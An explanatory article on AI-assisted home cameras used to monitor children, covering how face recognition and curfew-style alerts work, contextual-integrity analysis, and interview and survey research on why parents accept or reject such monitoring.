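# How people judge AI monitoring of children at home: safety and care weighed against privacy

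## What is AI monitoring of a child at home?

AI monitoring of a child at home means using software to interpret data from cameras, microphones, door sensors and similar devices, in order to learn what the child does in the house or when the child comes and goes. The parent may be in the next room, at work or asleep. Recognition software can turn camera footage that somebody would otherwise have to watch into a short message with a name, a place and a time.

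Home monitoring is related to location tracking, in which a parent follows a child's position through a phone, watch or tag. Tracking shows where the device is, whereas a home camera shows what the child is doing and also records everyone else in view. Researchers have studied tracking far more than cameras in the home, so it helps to distinguish the two when reading the evidence.

### The devices

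Manufacturers sell most of this equipment for security, and parents adapt it to monitor their children. Tan, Wong and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 users of smart home cameras in the United States for *Monitoring Pets, Deterring Intruders, and Casually Spying on Neighbors* and found uses well beyond home security, including watching domestic workers and keeping souvenirs of family life. An indoor camera on a bookshelf streams to a phone and usually has a microphone and a speaker. A couple who bought one to watch the dog can also use it to check that their ten-year-old is back from school and tell the child to start on homework. This is remote supervision, which means watching, listening to or speaking to a child through a device while the parent is elsewhere. *Ring quietly launches robots to secure your smart home* (Henderson, 2026) describes two mobile indoor cameras from Ring, Amazon's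 home security brand, one that drives around the house and one that flies.

Video doorbells record when someone rings or something moves. Smart locks log each unlocking and, if every family member has a separate code, whose code opened the door. Door and window sensors use a magnet and a switch that lose contact when the door or window opens, and motion sensors detect a warm body moving through a room. Neither kind of sensor can distinguish a child from an intruder, but software can now combine their signals with a camera's. CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem* explains that Apple's Home app can treat events from a lock, a motion sensor, a light and a camera as one activity, so a parent gets one notice that somebody came home instead of four.

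Baby monitors are the oldest devices used to monitor children at home, and the only ones built for that purpose. General-purpose devices now do much of the same work. Smart speakers and displays can often act as an intercom between rooms or from a phone, and some listen for particular sounds, though Google offers this function only in the United States.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a 15-year-old with a 10 p.m. curfew climbs out of a ground-floor window at 11:40 p.m., and an outdoor camera covers that side of the house. Products on sale in 2026 can do nearly everything described below.

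Recording starts when the picture changes from one frame to the next or an infrared sensor detects a moving source of heat. This first step doesn't use AI. Porch lights have worked the same way for decades, and an animal can trigger the recording as easily as a child can.

In the first AI step, a neural network trained on many labelled images classifies the moving shape as a person, an animal or a vehicle. The software then converts the face in the frame into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so the software compares the new list with those stored for people the parent has already named. If one is close enough, the system attaches that person's name to the event.

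Face recognition may well fail at 23:40. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, it works at up to 3 or 4 metres on the company's sharper cameras and around 2 metres on the others, and it works best in daylight and when people walk straight towards the lens. A teenager leaving in the dark with their back to the camera is close to the worst case. If Ring's system doesn't recognise the face, it sends a generic alert for a person. Google's system can partly compensate because it also uses body size and the colour of clothing when the face is out of sight, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*.

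The system then applies a curfew rule, which sends an alert if the person is this child and the time is between 22:00 and 06:00. A window sensor with a timer could have done part of this long ago, by reporting that a bedroom window opened at 23:40, but the rule can now also depend on who the person is. A system that does all this is a curfew detector, and Wong, Valdez and colleagues (2023), in *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance*, included one among the imagined scenarios they discussed with 14 participants. Neither Ring nor Google seems to market a ready-made one. A parent would have to build it, perhaps with Google's "Help me create" tool for automating cameras, speakers and power outlets, and could do so only if the service lets a rule depend on a particular face.

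Ring might achieve the same result in a different way. Amazon (2025) announced plans for alerts that would learn a household's routines and report only departures from them, and Ring now lists an "Unusual Event Alert" as a test feature. Nobody would need to enter a curfew, and leaving at 23:40 might stand out simply because nobody in that house normally leaves then. Unlike the timer, this step would be AI. What counts as late, which families used to settle by arguing, would then depend partly on patterns in past footage.

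Another model then turns the frames into a sentence, such as "A person climbs out of a window and walks towards the street." Ring's version covers the first few seconds of activity, and Amazon designed it to describe only the main subject that caused the alert, so it would include the climb but might leave out a friend waiting at the kerb. Google's notices can come in two stages, and *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives the example of "Person seen", which the service later replaces with "Person rides bike outside". Any of these outputs can be wrong.

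Finally, the parent gets an alert on their phone and decides what to do. They can ring the teenager, go out and look, wait up in the kitchen, or say nothing until breakfast. The alert includes a time, an act and possibly a name, but not a reason, and a parent will probably respond very differently to a party than to a walk round the block after a row.

An older camera would have given a parent much less information. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* describes how cameras first detected motion, then people and packages, then familiar faces, before newer models could interpret video more broadly. With motion detection alone, the parent gets an alert that reads "motion detected, 23:40" and has to open the clip to see what happened. After a month of alerts set off by foxes, the parent may not wake up for it.

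### What the mainstream services offered in 2025 and 2026

In about eighteen months, recognition of named people, written descriptions and searchable footage all became ordinary paid features. Ring introduced written descriptions in June 2025. Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025) dates the US release of its face recognition to 9 December 2025 and gives "Mom at Front Door" as a sample alert. Amazon has since announced the feature for the UK. It is off until the owner turns it on, can recognize up to 50 people, and is unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec because of local laws.

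In 20 countries, Google's top subscription plan includes descriptions of each recorded event, a written "Home Brief" every evening on what happened that day, and search in plain language. Before the launch, 9to5Google listed "Did the kids play in the backyard this afternoon?" as a sample search. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that Google extended the descriptions and search to sounds in November 2026. The supported sounds include footsteps, screaming and crying. The camera has to see something before it starts recording, and the feature covers only non-verbal sounds, so it won't summarise a teenager's phone call.

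Apple came later, announcing generated descriptions and searchable clips for home cameras in June (Apple, 2026) and releasing that year's software updates on 14 September. Its cameras could already name people. Apple's *Use Face Recognition in Home on iPhone* explains how the owner gets a notice when somebody they have tagged in their photo library comes into view. Most parents already have many photos of their children in their library, so part of the set-up is done before they buy the camera. *Apple debuts the Apple Home Collection of smart devices* (Low, 2026) reports that the company added hardware in October, including cameras and door locks. Arlo, a smaller camera maker, is also adding footage summaries and a "Threat Assessment" feature, which *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires* (Morgan, 2026) covered in September.

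For a child, the ability to search recordings may matter more than alerts. An alert concerns one moment, and most parents would soon switch off alerts for their own family because children come and go all day. On Ring's system, switching off alerts for a person doesn't stop it recording them. The event is still saved in the history under their name, and the owner can filter for every video of them. Google suggests asking, for example, what time a brother named Keith was at the front door yesterday. A parent can ask the same about a daughter days later, even if nobody was worried at the time.

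### Who holds the controls

Wong and colleagues distinguish a device's primary users, who have more control over it and more access to it, from its non-primary users, who have less of both. In a family, the parent is usually the primary user and the child the non-primary user. The products build in this difference. Only the owner of a Ring account can set up and manage face recognition, while other people who share the account see the names in alerts but can't change anything. Google restricts its descriptions and search to adult administrators of the home.

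The line isn't perfectly sharp. Google bars household members under 13 in the United States from the library of saved faces but opens it to all other members, so a 15-year-old whose parents have added them to the app could look through it and perhaps label a few faces. A visiting friend doesn't have this access. When a new face is within range and clearly visible, Ring's software adds it to the owner's library, where it stays for 30 days unless the camera sees the person again. If the owner deletes the face, the software will add it again at the next visit. Ring leaves notification to owners, telling them to inform the people they save and warning that some laws require explicit consent from visitors.

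Tan and colleagues distinguish the frontend user, who owns and runs a device, from a backend user, such as a company or a hacker, who accesses it while the owner is barely aware of it or doesn't know. A child monitored at home therefore has two privacy problems, one with the parent who runs the device and one with any backend user. Wong and colleagues call relations between users and companies "vertical" and relations among users "lateral", and they note that research on digital privacy has traditionally dealt with the vertical kind.

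The makers' promises also deal with who outside the family can get at the data. Ring (2025), answering written questions about its face recognition, confirmed that the processing happens in the cloud and not on the camera. The feature doesn't work with Ring's end-to-end encryption, which is meant to keep footage unreadable to everyone but the owner, so a household has to choose between the two. Google keeps face data in the memory of its newer cameras and in the cloud for its older ones. Apple promises that after its servers handle a request, nobody, including Apple, can get at the data. A parent who worries about leaks or about faces on a company's servers has reason to compare these protections, but none of them hides anything from the parent. Even if a camera never connected to the internet, and the company could see nothing, a parent could still use it to watch a teenager.

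Monitoring can also be set up so that the parent sees less and a company sees more. Tan and colleagues mention earlier work on cameras and smart locks that suggested having a company audit the log of who enters the home, to ease tension between teenagers and parents.

### Contextual integrity

"Is it private?" is a poor question to ask about the 23:40 alert, because the answer depends on who is supposed to be kept out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more exact way of asking, under the name contextual integrity. On this theory a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which it occurs. A patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, and nothing is wrong. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, something is badly wrong, although the fact is the same and was never a secret to begin with. Nissenbaum describes any such flow by five parameters,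 and the curfew alert fills them in like this:

| Parameter | In the curfew alert |
|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | The 15-year-old, and any friend in the picture |
| Sender: who passes it on | The camera service, with no part played by the teenager |
| Recipient: who gets it | The parent, others who share the account, and the company if it processes the video |
| Type of information | Identity, time, place and the act of leaving, with a clip attached |
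| Condition of transfer (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle") | Automatic, under a rule the parent set, with or without the teenager's knowledge |

This is useful because we can change one entry at a time. Parents have always found out about some night-time departures, whether they heard the window, a younger brother told them, or the teenager owned up the next day. The recipient and the basic fact are the same as in the curfew alert, but the sender is different, and the alert takes away the teenager's chance to choose when and how to tell them. If the type of information changes so that the parent learns only that someone left after ten, the alert no longer reveals the friend at the kerb. If a parent forwards the clip to a group chat of aunts and uncles, the recipient changes, and many people who accept the alert would object to that. The condition of transfer may be the most important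 entry. The same message can reach the same phone under a rule that parent and child agreed on, or through covert monitoring by a camera that the child has never heard of.

Nissenbaum treats a break with established norms as a warning sign, but not as proof that the new practice is wrong. The next step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A family's purposes include getting a child through adolescence unhurt and raising an adult who can manage without supervision, and an alert at 23:40 could easily help with one and hinder the other. The theory is also hard to apply here because it needs norms to compare against. Doctors and patients have had a very long time to settle theirs, but families have had face-matching cameras for only a few years, and what counts as normal for a 15-year-old can differ between neighbouring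 houses or between two parents in the same house.

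## Why do some adults welcome a curfew detector or remote chaperone while others reject it?

Families have no settled norms for cameras that recognize a child's face, so one way to learn what people would accept is to show them such a camera and ask. Wong and colleagues did this with drawings, interviewing 14 adults in the United States in 2021 and publishing the results in 2023. Participants often both liked and disliked the idea. They talked about a child's safety and a parent's right to run the house as reasons for it, and raised objections about growing up, trust, and what parents are for.

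### The workbook

The researchers advertised on Craigslist around San Francisco and Seattle, and on social media, for people who owned a smart home device or dealt with someone else's. The pandemic moved the planned in-person interviews to Zoom, and because other people re-shared the posts, volunteers came from across the country. They were 22 to 60 years old, all had at least some college education, and 12 of the 14 lived in a big city or a suburb. This section keeps the researchers' labels, P1 to P14, because several people appear on more than one side of the argument.

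Each interview took 60 to 90 minutes, and participants received a $30 gift card. After some background questions, which the researchers didn't analyze, the interviewer shared a screen and showed a "design workbook" of ideas for products that don't exist or don't quite exist yet, each presented as a single picture with a short text. The researchers had narrowed at least 50 ideas to nine: three about parents and children, three about landlords and tenants, and three about residents and the domestic workers they hire. Everyone saw the ideas in the same order, starting with parents and children, and thought aloud while looking. After each group of three, the interviewer asked what seemed good or bad, how the people in the pictures might feel, and whether the participant had been through anything similar.

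The interviewer asked about "concerns" but never mentioned privacy, surveillance or any other value by name. People will choose privacy if a survey lists it as an option. In these interviews, anyone who talked about trust or freedom had raised it themselves, although pictures of people watching other people do suggest such topics.

In the first scenario, Out After Curfew Detector, cameras meant to keep intruders out also "help keep kids in". In Remote Chaperone, parents use smart cameras to monitor their children from somewhere else. In Drone Parents, cameras allow "a whole new level" of hovering by the "helicopter parent", who closely follows everything that happens to a child. The researchers wanted every scenario to be ethically ambiguous, with something to like and something to dislike. They also admit to using a few clichés, such as a child sneaking out of the window at night and an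 overprotective dad.

The curfew scenario was realistic. The home security company Frontpoint tells parents that its cameras, sensors and locks can help them make sure a teenager "isn't sneaking out of the house" after they go to bed.

Participants disagreed about all nine scenarios. A few liked nearly all of them and a few disliked nearly all of them, but most liked some and not others. P1, a 35-year-old graduate student who used to babysit, immediately said of the curfew detector that she could see why the parent might want it and the child might not.

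### Safety, care and whose house it is

Safety was the main reason people gave for liking the scenarios about children. P13, a 60-year-old operations manager, thought the curfew detector would help "keep them safe" by following a child's movements in and out of the bedroom and the house. P6, who is 36 and has children at home, said kids or teenagers "might really hate" Remote Chaperone, "but as a parent myself, I really like that." She thought it would be nice to have an eye on them.

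Neither woman names a danger in the words the researchers quote. They could be worried about a stranger, heavy drinking at a party, a 17-year-old driver, or a child alone at home with a pan of hot oil. Which danger they have in mind matters, because a curfew detector can only tell a parent that a child has left, while an indoor camera can help with the hot oil but not once the child is out of the house. They might well have named a danger if the interviewer had pressed them.

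It's also possible that they had no particular danger in mind and liked being able to check. Tan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the workbook study, noticed this among people who already owned cameras. Their interviewees valued the cameras for footage they had never watched and events that had never happened, because they could look if they needed to. The researchers call this "mere-potential" monitoring and think it gives owners a real sense of safety and control. A camera might give a parent that feeling without making the child any safer.

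Wong and colleagues group safety and care as one theme, and they interpret P6's wish to look in as a form of parental care. That is a fair reading, though no participant uses the word "care" in the quotations that defend a parent's monitoring of a child. Tan and colleagues use the term "care-based surveillance" for watching loved ones to look after them better or to show that one cares. Their examples are easy to sympathise with. One mother puts a camera near her three children while she works elsewhere in the house, because she "doesn't have extra eyes or ears". Another keeps a screen next to her work computer that shows her child playing outside, which isn't so different from glancing out of the kitchen window.

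Some critics worry about what happens when everyone monitors their family. Stark and Levy (2018), in *The Surveillant Consumer*, describe products for supervising family and other intimates as part of a "normalized duty of care". Alan Jacobs goes further in The Hedgehog Review's *79 theses on technology for disputation*, describing a culture where surveillance has become "the normative form of care". If Jacobs is right, a parent who doesn't buy the camera may start to look careless. Wong and colleagues draw on this criticism in warning that monitoring can strengthen an unequal relationship even if everybody accepts it, and can crowd out less watchful ways of caring. Fourteen interviews can't establish how many parents monitor out of care, and a Flemish survey of parents' motives is better evidence on that.

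P5, a 37-year-old finance manager and landlord, gave a different kind of reason. She said that "the house is my domain", so parents should be able to set the rules in a home they own. This justifies much more monitoring than the argument from safety, which no longer applies once the child is plainly all right. Taken at face value, ownership would justify monitoring a child's chat with a friend about a crush, and it would apply to a 17-year-old as much as to a toddler.

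P6 reasoned similarly about landlords. She did not object to cameras that enforce a limit on guests if the rental agreement allows them, since the property is the landlord's. Whether ownership can justify watching a child is a moral and legal question, but the idea met some resistance in the interviews. P9, a 50-year-old who has been a landlord and an apartment manager, pointed out that landlords enforce most leases loosely. Nobody objects if a guest stays an extra week and causes no trouble, and he thought a camera that caught every breach would be "micromanaging your tenants".

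Curfews surely work like leases in this respect. In many homes, a child with a ten o'clock curfew can come home at ten past if the bus was late, or at half past with a good excuse. A parent whose phone shows the exact arrival time can still overlook the lateness, but has to decide to do so.

### Growing up, trust and parenting

P9 also made the most vivid case against Remote Chaperone. He said children need to "be themselves", which includes being able to swear and "bad talk their parents in front of friends" without worrying that mum or dad can hear. P9 doesn't live with children, but P6, who does, raised similar concerns, as did P1, P5, P8, P13 and P14. Wong and colleagues interpret this to mean that time unobserved by parents is part of a child's development.

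P4, who is 24, compared the scenarios with his own childhood. When his parents were out, they checked in on him by ringing the landline, but they couldn't monitor him the whole time. In the terms of contextual integrity, the sender was P4 himself rather than a device, because his parents learned what he told them. A child on the phone can leave out that a friend is visiting, and a worried parent may see that as the flaw in the method.

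Two of the people whom Tan and colleagues interviewed had already experienced something like what P9 feared. A 19-year-old who shares a house with her mother says goodbye to friends, or to anyone male, a block away from the camera in case her mother is looking or listening. The family presumably didn't intend the camera to have that effect. A 41-year-old father felt a "subtle pressure" to be on his best behaviour and not play video games, partly because his mother-in-law lived with the family and could open the camera app. He only noticed the pressure after he had stopped using the cameras during a house move. These are only two people, and both are adults, but if a man who bought the cameras himself behaves differently in front of them, a teenager very likely will too.

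Half of the group (P1, P3, P4, P5, P6, P9 and P11) also objected that the scenarios suggested parents mistrust their children. This objection has little to do with how much the camera reveals. A child who finds a plain sensor on the bedroom window learns that their parent doesn't trust them, even though the sensor records no pictures or sound. This might be true even if the parent never reads the alerts. But the effect depends on the child's past behavior, since a teenager who has already climbed out of the window three times won't be surprised that their parents don't trust them.

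Some participants thought monitoring could improve a relationship, but the paper doesn't report anyone expecting a curfew detector to bring a parent and a teenager closer. Its examples are all about tenants and workers. P6, for instance, thought cameras might spare residents and plumbers some awkward conversations.

*You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of internet-connected devices and personal relationships, found that 46 of 508 survey respondents (9%) had disagreements at home about using such devices for monitoring. That figure includes disagreements between housemates as well as between parents and children. It could easily miss a child who dislikes the camera but sees no point in arguing.

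P7, who lives in a household of seven with his wife, children, mother and brother, said he "grew up without limits" and that the scenario was "like taking the parenting out of being a parent". He objects to handing the job to a device, and doesn't seem to be asking for stricter parents. If a father waits up in the kitchen, his teenager can see that he has lost sleep to do it, whereas getting a notification takes no effort.

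P1 described something similar from her years of babysitting. She loved the children and appreciated that their parents cared who she was. If cameras managed the arrangement, she would still do the job for the money, but she thought she would end up "just checking the boxes". *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) found that families who discussed AI safety assistants also wanted parents and children to keep talking to each other directly.

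Whether a device replaces parenting probably depends on what the parent would have done without it. P7's objection is weaker when the parent couldn't have been there anyway, as with a mother on a night shift who can't wait up in the kitchen. The father who felt the subtle pressure had bought his indoor cameras partly so that he could press a button and say "hi" to his girls, and he would use the intercom when they ignored his texts. The cameras sometimes gave him a little more contact with them.

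Participants P1, P8 and P12 also worried that women and girls would be monitored disproportionately in some of the scenarios. The paper doesn't specify which ones. A curfew detector that recognises faces would make this easy, since a parent could set a rule for a daughter but not for a son.

### The same people on both sides

Everyone the researchers quote in defence of parental monitoring also appears among those with worries about it, so the participants can't be divided neatly into one group for safety and another for privacy.

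| Participant | Lives with | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5, aged 37 | Spouse | Parents may set the rules because "the house is my domain" | Worried about children's autonomy and the message of mistrust |
| P6, aged 36 | Spouse and children | Would like to look in on her children remotely | Worried about children's autonomy and the message of mistrust |
| P9, aged 50 | Spouse | Would accept a curfew detector as a punishment with an end date | Children need to talk freely with friends; saw a message of mistrust |
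| P13, aged 60 | Spouse | A curfew detector would help keep children safe | Worried about children's autonomy |

Eleven of the 14 participants raised at least one of the objections about autonomy, mistrust or parenting, but they did not necessarily all reject the systems. The researchers note who raised each point but not how much weight they gave it, and P6 understood the objection but still wanted the camera.

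P13's answers show how much a judgment can depend on who is being monitored. She thought the curfew detector would keep children safe. She would also like a camera on a small child's babysitter, but only if the babysitter knew about it and agreed, "just in fairness to them". As a tenant, she didn't want any of the devices in her own building. She considered herself a good tenant and asked why she would want something "potentially tracking my behavior", an objection that plenty of 15-year-olds would make about themselves.

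P8, who is 22, was among those worried about children's autonomy. He had also worked with disabled children in their homes, and said he wouldn't feel invaded if a family recorded him at work to make sure their child was safe. These views are more consistent than they first appear, because accepting a camera on an adult who could harm a child doesn't commit him to accepting one on the child.

Concern for safety doesn't always favor the parents. P1 imagined giving babysitters access to the recordings so that they could spot abuse by the parents. She said a sitter sees a very intimate picture of a family, and she wondered about a mother who might be giving her teenage daughter an eating disorder. A camera that only that mother controls would do little for her daughter's safety.

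A single scale from safety to privacy leaves out much of what people said. On that scale, the child gains whenever the parent learns less, and the family only has to find the right point in between. But a parent could replace the camera with a window sensor, learn much less, and still leave the child feeling mistrusted. If the parent stopped watching and let the software issue the reprimands, the child would have more privacy, but P7's complaint would apply even more strongly. Wong and colleagues found that privacy was rarely anyone's only or most important concern, even though they had designed the scenarios around surveillance.

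Some people do trade privacy against oversight. P6 wants to give her children "some semblance of privacy" but also wants to be able to check on them, so she looks for an arrangement that gives her some of both. But privacy and oversight aren't the only things people weigh.

The researchers deliberately drew scenarios with good and bad sides, and they think this ambiguity may partly explain the mixed reactions. They also asked how everyone in the picture might feel, which may have added to the ambivalence. Most of the camera owners whom Tan and colleagues interviewed said much less on behalf of the people being filmed. One man saw no need to tell guests about his camera because, he said, "It's my house." People may be more even-handed about a drawing than about a device they have bought.

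Still, people who own cameras can have second thoughts too, even without being shown a workbook. The father with the intercom used to say "let's check the cameras" when he suspected his nephew of lying, for example about finishing a chore. He began saying it to his own children, but stopped because he didn't want to use the camera "as a weapon".

### The compromises they suggested

P6 would keep the camera but look only if she heard that something was going wrong. This asks very little of her and would leave her children unwatched on most days, but they would have to take her word for it. She decides what counts as going wrong, the children probably can't tell whether she is looking, and an ordinary smart camera keeps saving clips that she can search later. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) describes a caregiver in China who keeps the cameras covered or disabled until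 monitoring becomes necessary. This is a stronger version of the same idea because a child can at least see a cover.

P9 would put a time limit on the curfew detector. He saw it as a punishment for misbehaviour, "a form of being grounded", and suggested that it might stay up for six months and come down within that time if the child didn't try to disable it. This addresses the objection about mistrust fairly directly, because the child knows why the camera is there and can expect the mistrust to end, although six months is a long time for a 15-year-old. P9 also said that parent and child should decide on it together, but the speech he made up for the parent begins by telling the child that they are being punished and how long the camera will stay, which sounds more like the parent imposing a punishment than the two of them agreeing on one.

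P3, a 28-year-old engineer, suggested a less revealing device: a smartwatch with a geofence, which is a boundary on a map that triggers an alert when the watch crosses it. The parent learns that the child has left but sees no picture and hears no conversation. But this turns home monitoring into location tracking, because the watch, unlike a home camera, goes out with the child unless the child leaves it at home.

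A door sensor avoids that problem. P9 suggested one for checking that a pet sitter or domestic worker had come to the house, and thought it would be enough for that. He didn't propose it for children, but it would suit a curfew quite well. A parent would learn that the back door had opened, but not which of two teenagers had gone out, so some families would end up arguing about who had left, which a camera would have shown.

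In Nissenbaum's terms, P3 would change the type of information that reaches the parent, while P6 and P9 would change only the conditions under which it flows. A family could do both by using a door sensor that everyone knows about and removing it at the end of term. P7 might still object, because a device would be doing something he thinks a parent should do.

### How far the study reaches

Wong and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalise, and their evidence about parents is particularly thin. They list only five of the 14 participants as living with children (P2, P6, P7, P10 and P11), and they don't give the children's ages, so it isn't clear how many of the five had teenagers. They report nothing that P2 said and quote P10 only on tenants. They list P11 among the people who saw a message of mistrust, but include no quotation. Of the five, only P6 and P7 are quoted on these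 scenarios, and they disagree.

The case for acceptance rests on even fewer people. Wong and colleagues write that several parents saw the scenarios as keeping their children safe, but they then cite P13, who didn't disclose whether she lived with children. The researchers list only a spouse in her household, so it is unclear whether she has ever raised children. P5, who gave the argument from ownership, also lives with only a spouse. Their reasons are still worth considering, but presenting them as the views of parents with children at home would overstate the evidence.

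The team interviewed no children because it didn't have ethics approval for participants under 18. It included P8 and P12, younger adults who live with a parent, as stand-ins. P12 was 28, so he would have been 15 in about 2008, well before ordinary families had cameras that streamed to a phone. The paper doesn't quote either man on the scenarios about parents and children.

Everyone in the study had also used smart home devices before, so it leaves out families who reject them. All of the participants lived in the United States, which the researchers note had no national data privacy law and has a culture that encourages private ownership. People there may be more inclined to feel that "the house is my domain" than people in some other places.

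The fixed order of the scenarios may also have affected responses. Participants saw Drone Parents, with its mocking title, just before the interviewer asked for their overall views on monitoring children. The researchers accept that earlier scenarios may have influenced reactions to later ones. A group that had seen only the curfew detector might have viewed it more favourably.

The study also can't show whether people accept monitoring more readily when it is described as care, because every participant saw the same wording. To test this, researchers would have to show two groups of parents the same picture of a window at 23:40, tell one group that the camera helps keep kids safe and the other that it helps keep kids in, and compare their answers.

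## Do parents monitor out of care, and does calling it care make it more acceptable?

Whether calling monitoring "care" makes it more acceptable may depend on who calls it that. Care framing means presenting monitoring as protection or affection. It can come from a mother who opens the camera app because she is worried about her son, the company that sold her the camera and suggested that good mothers check, or a researcher who writes "to keep your child safe" into a survey question. Evidence about one of these isn't evidence about the others.

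A survey and several sets of interviews cover parents' own reasons for monitoring. Critics have written a lot about what sellers say, but much less about whether it persuades parents. There is hardly any research on the effect of wording alone.

### The reasons parents give

The most detailed numbers come from an online survey conducted in the autumn of 2022 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Dereymaeker, Schokkenbroek and colleagues (2024) analysed it in *Smarter homes, smarter surveillance?* The 715 adults in the study all had a partner, a child aged 25 or under, or both, and 322 of them were parents.

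Ninety of the parents owned a smart camera or video doorbell. Of these, 52.2% had used a camera to watch what a child was doing and 43.3% to see whether a child was at home. Fewer had used one to see what time a child came in (31.1%) or who the child was spending time with (27.8%). These figures count anyone who had done it at least once, so they don't measure how often parents did it.

Parents who had monitored a child in any of 11 ways rated eight possible reasons for doing so from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). People who had monitored a partner rated a nearly identical list.

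| Reason | Average when monitoring a child | Average when monitoring a partner |
|---|---|---|
| To protect them against others with bad intentions | 4.13 | 2.65 |
| Wanting oversight or control over what they do | 3.72 | 2.44 |
| Part of contemporary parenthood, or of a contemporary relationship | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Child too young or inexperienced to go without control | 3.36 | not asked |
| Managing the household efficiently | 3.26 | 3.19 |
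| Curiosity | 2.84 | 3.25 |
| Not always feeling secure as a parent or partner | 2.81 | 2.71 |
| Thinking the child does bad or naughty things, or the partner wrong things | 2.55 | 2.20 |
| Not trusting the partner enough | not asked | 2.13 |

Protection was well ahead of the other reasons for monitoring children, which is good evidence that parents see their monitoring as care. It is weaker evidence about cameras, because parents gave one set of reasons for all 11 ways of monitoring, which included tracking apps, reading a child's phone and following their social media. A father worried about strangers on Instagram would have ticked the same box as one worried about the back door. The list of reasons also had no item for accidents, so a parent who watches a toddler near the stairs had no obvious way to say so.

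Dereymaeker and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to rise and fall together. They found two groups of reasons. The first, which they named "responsible parenthood", contained protection, oversight, contemporary parenthood and the child's inexperience. The second, which they named "negative traits", contained the parent's insecurity, suspicion of bad behaviour, curiosity and household efficiency, though household efficiency seems slightly out of place under that label.

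The researchers chose the name "responsible parenthood", but "parental control" would fit the same data. The reason most closely tied to the group as a whole was the wish for oversight or control, with a loading of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match), followed closely by protection at 0.77. Parents who rated protection highly also tended to rate control highly, so it may be a mistake to ask whether a given parent monitors out of care or out of a wish for control.

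Asking people for their motives after they have acted is also unreliable. Dereymaeker and colleagues warn that the reasons parents gave may have driven the monitoring or may be justifications that came later. A mother who read her daughter's messages in a temper could sincerely remember it months later as protection. They also warn that people may have given answers that made them look good.

When mothers discuss baby monitors online, it is hard to separate their reasons from how they present them. *Mothers discourses on baby monitors* (Michoud, Locke and del Río Carral, 2025) analysed 43 posts on the British parenting site Mumsnet. In one, a pregnant woman is choosing between a plain audio monitor and one with a mat that detects movement. She writes that she knows a monitor doesn't prevent cot death, but her family has been through a cot death, and she thinks the mat "just adds a little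 reassurance". She doesn't want video because she would sit watching it and never relax.

Michoud and colleagues interpret such posts as mothers presenting surveillance as part of good mothering, and point out that phrases like "a little reassurance" protect the writer from criticism. They may well be right, since this mother was writing to strangers who might judge her. But a death in the family gave her a real reason to worry. She also knows the limits of what she is buying, so advertising doesn't seem to have fooled her.

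In other interview studies, parents describe mixed feelings more than a simple motive. For *A Bird's Eye View*, Dungey (2024) interviewed 21 parents and 8 children in Munich about location tracking. The parents found tracking useful for keeping their children safe, but they also wanted their children to become independent and wondered whether they should control everyday movements at all. Dungey calls this "moral friction". *Reframing parental surveillance*, a conference paper based on interviews with 24 mothers who monitor their middle-school children, rejects the assumption that such parents are simply strict.

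The closest study to home monitoring comes from urban China. *'Absent Mothers, Present Motherhood'* (2026) draws on interviews with 6 mothers and 11 children about home cameras. The cameras let mothers carry out some of their duties from a distance, but also infringed the children's privacy. Some children behaved well for the camera, while others resisted it even though their mothers were using it to look after them. In some families, this resistance led to negotiations over what the mother could see, which gave her a new conflict to deal with from far away.

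### The same camera, pointed at a partner

People's judgments depend heavily on whom they are watching. Dereymaeker and colleagues asked everyone to imagine owning all the devices and to rate how likely they would be to use each one, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). The questions about children and partners differed only in that word. The intention to use a camera to watch what somebody does averaged 3.22 for a child and 1.96 for a partner.

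That gap is larger than one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary around their average. Scores were higher for children on all 11 items. Even so, 3.22 is only a little above the middle of the scale, so these parents were willing rather than keen.

They were less willing to check when a child came home. Using a doorbell to see what time a child gets home averaged 2.94, the lowest of the four camera items, while using a camera to see whether the child was at home averaged 3.27. Dereymaeker and colleagues conclude that people prefer monitoring that reveals general rather than specific information. Perhaps knowing that a child is home relieves worry, while knowing the exact arrival time mostly leads to arguments. But the two items also mention different devices, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the device.

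The contrast between monitoring a child and monitoring a partner fits contextual integrity fairly well. The camera collects the same type of information in both cases, but the relationship between the person recorded and the person watching differs, because a parent has a duty to look after a child who can't yet manage alone, whereas a partner is an equal who can object or leave.

The survey can't establish that people accept monitoring of children because they see it as care. The item, "I would use a camera to see what my child does", gave no reason for watching, so respondents had to supply their own. Replacing "child" with "partner" probably changed the reason that came to mind, but it also changed the age of the person being watched, their dependence on the watcher and the law that applies to them. It may also have brought abuse to mind, since researchers have mostly studied partner surveillance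 as a form of violence. The whole 1.26-point gap could be due to the relationship rather than to any idea of care.

Two smaller features of the design also complicate the comparison, though neither is likely to explain a gap this large. Everyone answered the questions about children first, which may have made the partner versions look worse by contrast. And 290 people answered both sets, while many in the partner group had no children.

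Among parents, the wish for oversight or control belonged with protection, but among partners it was linked most strongly to the group of reasons about distrust and insecurity, and more weakly to the group the researchers called caring intentions.

People who monitor their partners sometimes call it care too. Dereymaeker and colleagues cite two studies, one of dating teenagers and one of phone apps, in which people described such monitoring as a sign of care or proof of love. In both cases, the researchers treated this explanation as a justification after the fact. Parents who say the same about monitoring a child are usually believed. That is fairly reasonable, because parents have a duty that partners don't, but researchers using a questionnaire can't detect an excuse from a parent any more easily than one from a partner.

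### Telling the child

We might expect parents who monitor out of care to be open about it, and most of the Flemish parents said they would be. Asked how they would use the technology, 43.2% said they would discuss it with the child, and 34.5% would tell the child without discussing it. Another 13.0% wouldn't have a conversation, although the child might suspect or know. The remaining 9.3% (30 parents) wouldn't want the child to know, which would make the monitoring covert.

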